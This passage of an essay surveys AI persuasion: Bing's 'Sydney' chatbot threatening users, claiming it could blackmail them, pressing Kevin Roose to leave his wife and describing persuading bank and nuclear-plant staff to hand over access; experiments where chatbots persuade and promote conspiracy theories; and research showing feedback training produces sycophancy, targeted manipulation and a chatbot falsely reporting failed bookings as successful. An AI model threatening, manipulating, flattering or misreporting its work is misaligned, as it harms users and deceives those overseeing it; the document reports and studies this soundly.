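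Von Hagen published the exchange and told Time that he did not feel at risk, because the tool's capabilities were limited. A threat that a chatbot cannot carry out can still deter someone who believes it. At least one forum user wrote a post titled *I am scared of posting negative takes about Bing's AI*. That user still posted, but others with the same fear may have kept quiet.

### Two hours with Kevin Roose

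On the evening of 14 February, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. He published the whole transcript with his column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). At first, Roose influenced the chatbot much more than it influenced him. About fifteen messages in, he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people repress, and encouraged the chatbot to describe its own. When it called him "pushy and manipulative", he apologised and asked whether they could be friends, and the conversation went on.

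After more than forty messages from Roose, the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose answered that he was married. The chatbot replied that he and his spouse did not love each other, that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring and that he needed to be with Sydney. In his column, Roose described this as an attempt to convince him to leave his wife, and many news reports repeated the claim. The transcript shows that the chatbot never explicitly told him to leave her, but telling a married man "you need to be with me" strongly implies it.

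The chatbot needed no email account or hacking skill for any of this, because its user could carry out the action. If Roose had come to doubt his marriage, for example, he could have ended it himself.

He did not comply. He told the chatbot that part of him suspected it was manipulating him by "love-bombing", and he tried to change the subject to films, programming languages and garden rakes. It gave him sensible advice on rakes, then returned to the subject of love.

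The conversation still affected him, and he had trouble sleeping afterwards. He had recently written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, and he now withdrew the endorsement. He also stopped thinking that factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems and began to worry more about their influence on users. The chatbot had not asked for any of these changes in his feelings and beliefs.

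When Roose asked the chatbot how it would hack into any system on the internet, a safety filter removed its answer. According to his note in the transcript, the chatbot had begun to explain that it would persuade bank employees to hand over customer information and nuclear plant employees to hand over access codes. This is how the oracle argument describes a text system acquiring means through its human readers. But Bing could not contact anyone, so a bank employee would have had to open a chat with it first.

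### Blackmail and a love triangle

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on computing, talked to the chatbot on 16 February, the day Roose's column appeared. Time quotes it as telling him, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The message then disappeared. Lazar (2023) posted a screen recording on Twitter and reported another message in which the chatbot threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Roose.

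Blackmail requires a damaging secret and somebody to tell it to, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had either. It also could not kill the user. The deletion shows that Microsoft had a filter for such messages, but the filter did little for the user because it acted after the text had appeared on the screen.

Lazar also received a very different appeal that day. In his notes for a talk, *Ethics for Generative Agents*, he quotes the chatbot proposing that he, Roose and it could be "a team, a family, a love triangle". It asked for his "cooperation and support" but didn't specify what he should do, so he could hardly have complied. He publicised the exchange instead, and argued that the danger was the use of AI to manipulate people on a mass scale, not a runaway AI.

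A threat frightens only readers who believe the writer can act on it, and anyone who understood what Bing was could dismiss that idea. Bing's declarations of love could affect readers without that belief. Roose knew that the model was predicting likely words, wrote that it was not sentient, and was unsettled anyway. His exposure lasted one evening, so it is weak evidence about attachment built over weeks.

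### The loop through published transcripts

Each session started without any memory of earlier ones, but the chatbot could find accounts of some of them on the web. Users posted striking replies, journalists wrote about them, and the chatbot's search tool could then retrieve the posts and articles when someone asked about them. The retrieved text became part of the input for the model's next reply. If that text described a vengeful chatbot called Sydney, a vengeful reply was a natural continuation.

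Von Hagen's case is the clearest, because the chatbot used his own tweets about the rules to accuse him. Similar cases followed within days. Tangermann's *Bing AI Responds After Trying to Break Up Writer’s Marriage* reports that when the writer Alex Kantrowitz asked the chatbot about its conversation with Roose, it complained that Roose had "exploited and abused" it. Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* describes how it called a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica "the culprit and the enemy" over his coverage. It told the Tom's Hardware reporter that Roose's article was a hoax and that it would like to sue him.

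Some evidence suggests that the published material helped to produce the behaviour as well as giving it a subject. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried and failed to reproduce other users' strange conversations by copying their prompts. He finally got the hostile persona by following up on von Hagen's tweet. This evidence is only suggestive, because Microsoft was updating the system at the time and the updates may be why the copied prompts failed.

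The loop resembles a self-fulfilling prediction, in that describing the chatbot as hostile could make it more hostile. Bing could read the web but not write to it. Users also gave it a way to put text there by posting transcripts, mostly because the transcripts were alarming or funny.

However, the chatbot's own statements about what it had read are poor evidence of the loop. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, found that it listed examples it claimed were from a blog post, but none of them appeared there. Users who asked about Roose's article had also raised the subject themselves, so some of the replies about Roose may have depended more on the question than on anything the search tool retrieved. In Lazar's exchange, too, either he or a search result could have introduced Roose's name.

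A slower version of the loop may run through training data. Longreads summarises a later article in which Roose reported that other chatbots were hostile when he asked about himself. He believed they had learned from the coverage to associate his name with Sydney's demise. If he was right, switching off web search would not have prevented their hostility.

### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on turns

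Microsoft blamed long conversations in its post on the first week. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. The company then capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. When it announced the cap, it wrote that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft also stopped the chatbot from talking about itself, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft places limits on Bing chatbot after alarming behavior* (2023).

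The explanation fits Roose's conversation well. A cap of 5 turns would have ended the conversation when the chatbot refused to show him its rules, long before any mention of love. But Roose changed the subject to the shadow self at about the point where Microsoft thought sessions began to go wrong, so it is impossible to tell from his transcript how much of the chatbot's behavior was due to the conversation's length and how much to his questions.

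According to Fox Business, von Hagen introduced himself and asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, and it called him a threat in its answer. Conversation length does not explain this response, since the exchange would have fit within the five-turn cap. The ban on self-discussion probably did more than the cap to prevent exchanges of this kind.

Microsoft soon raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, after many users asked for longer chats, according to the company's *The new Bing and Edge*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) gives the limits on 8 March as 10 and 120, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reports 30 and 300 by 1 June. Even the 30-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation before the chatbot told him it loved him.

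Microsoft imposed the original cap quickly, but there had been a warning. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint about a chatbot named Sydney that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022. When the user mentioned reporting it, the chatbot allegedly replied that this was useless and that nobody would listen. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing an earlier version of Sydney in India. If the complaint was genuine, a public report on Microsoft's own website did not get the problem fixed before the February launch.

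### Harmless setting or clumsy system?

The episode can be read as support for the low-stakes premise, because the chatbot threatened people, pleaded with them and told one that his marriage was empty, and nobody complied. The refusals may also show only that this particular system was bad at influencing people.

The chatbot may have swayed users who never published their conversations. The known cases come from people who did: a student who had set out to test the chatbot's limits, a philosopher of computing and a technology columnist. A user whom the chatbot had talked into something would have had less reason to post the transcript. The chatbot did move some onlookers. Document Journal's *Bing GPT-powered AI chatbot Sydney lobotomized by Microsoft* (2023) reports that fans started a movement to "#FreeSydney" after Microsoft imposed its limits. Their campaign may have contributed a little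 to the relaxation of the cap, though many users wanted longer chats simply to search better.

There is also a lot of evidence that the chatbot was bad at manipulation. It contradicted Roose about his own dinner. It ended message after message by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it, and it barely changed its approach when he refused it. A skilled manipulator would at least have waited for him to mention a problem in his marriage. Because these attempts were so crude, we can infer very little from their failure about what a more persuasive system could do. Researchers have since measured persuasive skill in experiments.

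The second reading therefore seems to me the better one, but it does not follow that a more skilful chatbot would have succeeded with Roose. Most human strangers would also fail to persuade a contented husband to leave his wife in a single evening. The episode is better evidence about threats, which have little force when they come from any system whose readers know it can only write. They have more force when a chatbot gains tools.

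The psychologist Gary Marcus called the chatbot "autocomplete on steroids" in The Washington Post, and Roose suggested that it might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Neither explanation requires the model to have had a plan. A commenter under von Hagen's post dismissed the threats on the same grounds. Another replied that fiction has real effects, and cited two 12-year-old girls who attempted a murder after reading internet horror stories about a character called Slenderman.

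## Persuasion in a single conversation

Researchers test how persuasive chatbots can be by telling a capable model to change people's minds about a particular question, then measuring how far opinions move. Most of these experiments measure only beliefs, but one also measured whether people gave away money.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant first reads a statement, such as a proposal for a new law, and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a conversation in which a chatbot argues for the statement or to a control chat in which a chatbot talks about something unrelated. Afterwards, the participant rates the statement again.

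Researchers need the control chat because ratings can shift a little when people answer the same question twice. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 55 among people who talked to the persuader, and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The estimated effect is the 15-point rise minus the 2-point rise, or 13 points. Because researchers assigned people to the groups at random, a difference of that size between two large groups is unlikely to have any cause other than the persuader.

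An average change of 13 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a few people changed their minds completely while the rest didn't move at all.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three covered ten British policy proposals and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

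The researchers also sought out skilled human opponents. Besides randomly chosen crowd workers, they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and each did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In every group except the randomly chosen crowd workers, the best persuader could win £1,000.

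The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control chat, more than any human group did. The table gives the results in points on the 0–100 agreement scale.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
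| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. No individual debater did better than the AI's average. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters.

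Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

Much of this wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect was small, but it is some evidence that participants had not merely given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

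The contest also favored the AI in some respects. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who could paste prepared answers would be faster. Canvassers presumably do most of their persuading aloud, but here they had to type. The result therefore concerns text conversations between strangers, which is also how most people first use chatbots.

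### A pound for charity

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers or, in the control group, to a chatbot about something else. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The researchers told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

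Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated also gave more.

The difference between AI and canvassers is therefore about 15 pence, out of money that participants had only just received. The firm's real donors had given an average of about £36 each. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect of either kind of conversation. The experiment shows that a chatbot's text can change what people do with small sums in the next few minutes. It does not show whether the text would work as well for a standing order or a vote, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

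### Making the AI write at human length and speed

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers ran a version that had to write replies of human length and wait before sending them.

Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers corrected the limit each day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M*ₜ the model's average so far and *p*ₜ the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next day's target was

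ℓₜ = (*E* − *p*ₜ*M*ₜ) / (1 − *p*ₜ).

For example, if the goal is 50 words and the model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, the target for the second half is 40. The slowed-down AI averaged 55 words per reply, with a delay of 92 seconds.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This result may slightly overstate the AI's persuasiveness, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns against the debaters' 4.7, so it still wrote more in total. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered.

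The researchers think the advantage comes from how many factual claims a fast writer can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%.

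This counts against the idea that the reader acts as a check. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new one arrives roughly every 23 seconds. Participants had almost no sense of which persuaders were unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Much of the chat looks like rational persuasion because it contained facts and reasons, but nobody had time to inspect them.

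The result is also the best available evidence on the effect of restricting a text channel. Making the AI's replies four-fifths shorter, and slowing them down, reduced its effect by only about 30%, from nearly 14 points to just under 10. The restricted system was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Before their coaching, the debaters made even fewer checkable claims, only about three per conversation, and still moved people by 8.3 points.

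Removing the conversation doesn't remove the effect either. In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5. Their agreement rose by 6.9 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation with the same model. Limiting a model to a short list of permitted answers, as in the low-bandwidth oracle, is a far tighter restriction than any of these, because it leaves no room for an argument.

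### What makes a model more persuasive

The 2025 experiments, the largest of their kind, tested which features of a model affect how persuasive it is. They covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model associated with an extra 1.6 points of agreement.

Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a finished model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also tried their own post-training. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would move the listener, had the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models,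 which had started at 7.3, and made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference.

The instructions given to the chatbot also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight, including instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and simply to "Be as persuasive as you can". The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. The instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than the simple one.

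Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive, by 0.43 points on average and by no more than one point with any method. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions trained them on data that also included details such as age and party. The result somewhat eases the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each individual. But a dozen facts describe a person only thinly, and a chatbot that someone has confided in for months has far more information about them.

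The more persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining all the most effective settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

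The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They therefore lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product, perhaps because a model that must keep producing claims runs short of good ones.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested the same fact-based instruction on newer models, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so, cutting GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking its side from 20 percentage points to 11. In the conversations, explicit sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion, while suggestions of something to do, such as calling a representative, had a strong one.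 These are only correlations, and a model may suggest action to people who are already changing their minds, but they are a reason not to treat the number of claims as the whole explanation.

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, a 30-to-60-second video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. Here too, the chatbots had the advantage of much more time to persuade people.

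### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, a model should be able to talk people into falsehoods about as easily as out of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it.

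In the first of four studies, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o from which they had removed nearly all the safeguards. On a 0–100 scale, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The two averages are too close to separate statistically. The pattern underneath differed, though: 16% of those who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. (These are changes from before to after, without a control chat. The researchers left it out because earlier studies of this type had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.)

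The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and nearly as effectively. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted a theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, possibly because it told them their suspicions were right.

When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, promoting the theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while arguing against them worked about as well as before. Part of the reduction came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often drifting into arguing against it once it began to list the facts. The model was also less persuasive than before when it did argue for the theory.

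The remaining 4.6 points are worrying in a different way, because a model can mislead with true statements. For example, it could correctly say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, but leave out that the white trails behind aircraft are mostly ice. A fact-checker checking such a conversation line by line might find nothing to correct.

The researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, and the results differed sharply. Belief in the theory each model was supposed to promote rose by 23.2 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory. So the danger depends heavily on developers' choices.

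Participants' behaviour also did not always change in line with their beliefs. In this last study, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Promoting one raised that proportion by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok, and neither increase was clearly more than chance. People may hesitate to publicly endorse something they have only just started to believe. That hesitation usefully limits how often new beliefs lead to action, at least when the action is public.

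The new beliefs were easy to undo. In the first study, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chat rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But outside a laboratory, people misled by a chatbot usually don't get this kind of correction.

### Labels, warnings and arguing back

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Labeling a chatbot as an AI did little to reduce persuasion in an experiment on 1,500 British adults, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 0–100 scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Participants learned little from the label, since at least 98% in every group knew they had talked to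 an AI.

Other participants saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the side it would take, its method and the order to hide its purpose. The chatbot's effect on them was 6.3 points, about half as large. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't leave early, but they had to complete at least two rounds, and people who receive such a notice from a real campaign might never start the conversation.

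A general warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without revealing anything about that particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), which was a modest reduction of about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no clear difference. The warnings did not measurably reduce participants' trust in AI generally.

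The general warning seems more useful than disclosing the chatbot's instructions, because a deployer who wants to mislead people will not publish honest instructions. Neither would help much against a chatbot that influences people without being told to, since there would be no instruction to disclose and users would have no particular reason to see the conversation as an attempt to persuade them.

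One reason people might need reminding to resist is that they don't see the point of arguing with a machine. In *From People to Prompts*, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however", defended their own position less, and changed their minds more.

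Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so someone who just listens is easier to persuade. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed. When the experimenters told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. It also shrank when participants received a message they could not answer. Tomaino gives no effect sizes in this account. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which it made little difference whether people thought their partner was human.

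If the finding holds, it may help explain why the AI persuaded less when its replies were short and slow. Participants rated this restricted AI as more human-like than the unrestricted one, by 7.5 points out of 100, so some may have taken it for a person and argued back. In that case, the smaller number of claims it made would not be the only reason.

### Instructed to persuade, paid to listen

In all these experiments, researchers prompted the model to change the listener's mind in a particular direction. The results measure how well a model can persuade on behalf of someone who wants it to. The oracle argument also requires something in the system's own goals or training that favours steering people, which these experiments don't test for. An effect of 13 points therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot steers users who ask it ordinary questions.

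The participants had also agreed to listen, and the researchers paid them, so the experiments skip what Simon considers the harder part, getting people's attention. Payment doesn't fully explain why participants kept listening, because those in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further than Linch, arguing that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside the studies.

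These experiments also test only one conversation, or a few, with a chatbot the participant has no history with. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and an eight-week experiment has since tested this with covert persuasion. People might be influenced more by a chatbot they consult every day than by an unfamiliar one, or they might learn to discount what it says. Costello and colleagues found signs of both. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but people who used it often were harder to persuade.

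## How training for user approval rewards influence over the user

A chatbot can come to influence its users even if nobody instructs it to persuade them, because companies train it partly on whether people like its replies. This training favours whatever earns approval, including agreeing with people.

### From ratings to a habit

A company starts with a model that predicts text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then collects ratings, typically by showing a person two replies to the same message and asking which is better. That person may be a paid rater or an ordinary user, and some companies also use one-click reactions such as a thumbs-up. The company uses these choices to train a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Finally, the chatbot writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and the company adjusts the chatbot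 to make high-scoring replies more likely.

That last stage can turn a modest bias in the ratings into a consistent habit. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. Before the last stage, the model agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. When raters compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 60% of the time.

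Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a common way to turn choices into scores, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to the other. Here the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. In the idealised form of the last stage, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e* to the power of β times its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. β measures how hard the company optimises. The odds of agreement therefore become

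(30/70) × 1.5^β.

| β | Share of replies that agree, if 60% of choices favour agreement | Share that agree, if 60% of choices favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

In the first case, raters preferred the correction 40% of the time, but after strong optimisation the chatbot gives it only 4% of the time. If the ratings lean slightly the other way, as in the second case, the same procedure can almost eliminate false agreement.

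The example simplifies an analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. The researchers also measured the bias in publicly available preference models. For each of a set of factual questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average scores the models gave. Agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

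One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the Great Wall example, a penalty of 0.405 would return agreement to 30%, its level before optimisation, but no lower. The company would need software that reliably detects agreement, including implied agreement, and would have to know which beliefs are false.

### How biased are the ratings?

The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though truthfulness also helped. The paper also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time,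 but a correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply. On the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing reply still scored higher than the explained correction almost half the time.

Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during this stage of Claude 2's training, but the chatbot was already sycophantic before the stage began, so ratings were not the only cause.

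A newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker bias. It examined three sets of human ratings and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. In the Anthropic set, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Without the ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time, close to the figure in the Great Wall example. But much of this preference appeared where the user was right. In a third set, Community Alignment, raters from five countries showed almost no preference for agreement.

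The bias also depends on the topic and the rater. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters in Chatbot Arena, a site where people rate replies to their own messages, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the gap was −2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate replies to their own messages would be more biased, since they probably share the mistakes in them. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the Anthropic set fits less well, because its raters judged replies as if they had written the messages themselves and the gap was only 3.4 points.

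Replacing the raters with an AI judge may not remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring instructions for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. The instructions rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". After 1,000 training steps, small models trained to show 20 such qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to produce this effect. Among 20 randomly chosen qualities, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

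### Serving the user or changing the user

The Great Wall example treats people's preferences as fixed, but a reply can change the preferences of the person who rates it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal account of this problem. They write θ for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. In a simplified version of their notation, a person in state θ gives reply *y* the rating *R*_θ(*y*). If reading the reply changes the person's state to θ′ before they rate it, the reward is

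*R*_θ′(*y*).

A chatbot can therefore raise its reward in two ways. It can write a reply that the person, as they are, would rate more highly, or it can change the person so that they give higher ratings. For example, someone who asks for criticism of a business plan may be pleased by a chatbot that finds a real flaw. They may be just as pleased by one that convinces them the plan is brilliant, so that they no longer want criticism. If they give both replies the same rating, training on ratings alone rewards both equally.

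Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if the likely course of θ differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every strategy that scores best on it influences the person. Influence in this sense is not necessarily bad, since a good maths tutor also influences pupils.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The ratings add up to 0 over two rounds and 800 over ten. A system that maximises the total over three or more rounds will always convert him, although Bob at the start would have wanted it never to do so.

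If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him is rewarded after a single round, because he gives his rating after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard chatbot training resembles this case, since people rate a reply after reading it. The two are most alike when users do the rating. A reply may sway a paid rater, but the training does not directly reward lasting changes in the people who later use the chatbot.

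Training a system to optimize only for near-term results doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow strategies like Bob's conversion, but it also doesn't account for long-term harm. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less later.

Forbidding all influence would rule out tutoring and therapy. Carroll and colleagues suggest a strict test that permits a strategy only if the person would prefer it to inaction in every state they could reach. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight possible objectives and concluded that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The same numbers could describe a man who hates running until he takes it up, and many people would approve of the system that got him started, so the numbers alone aren't enough to judge which influence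 is acceptable.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives produce manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained for safety, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to write more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

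The conversations took place in four settings. Some users talked about personal problems as if to a therapist, some wanted help with a booking, some asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, and some raised political questions. The researchers call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

When all the users were gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and left out the risks when a user was unsure about trying something harmful. When a booking failed, it told the user that it had succeeded. (The booking chatbot had a tool, but it deceived users through its text.)

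The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting gameable. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave normal advice to the other 98%. The gameable users were easy to recognise because their invented backgrounds suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed this hint. A model gets the most reward by treating the two groups differently, so training on feedback favours finding any cues that distinguish them.

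The researchers tried to prevent this in two main ways, with limited success:

- They mixed in standard safety training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.
- They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking at all.

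Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than it had before training. A company that relied on such tests could release the model without noticing anything wrong.

No real person took part, and the researchers call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic. The study shows that a common kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but it did not measure how many real users would. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, a 2026 follow-up with similar simulated users, found that safety training could increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the researchers designed the setting.

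### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta AI. Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to this prediction. It randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million messages.

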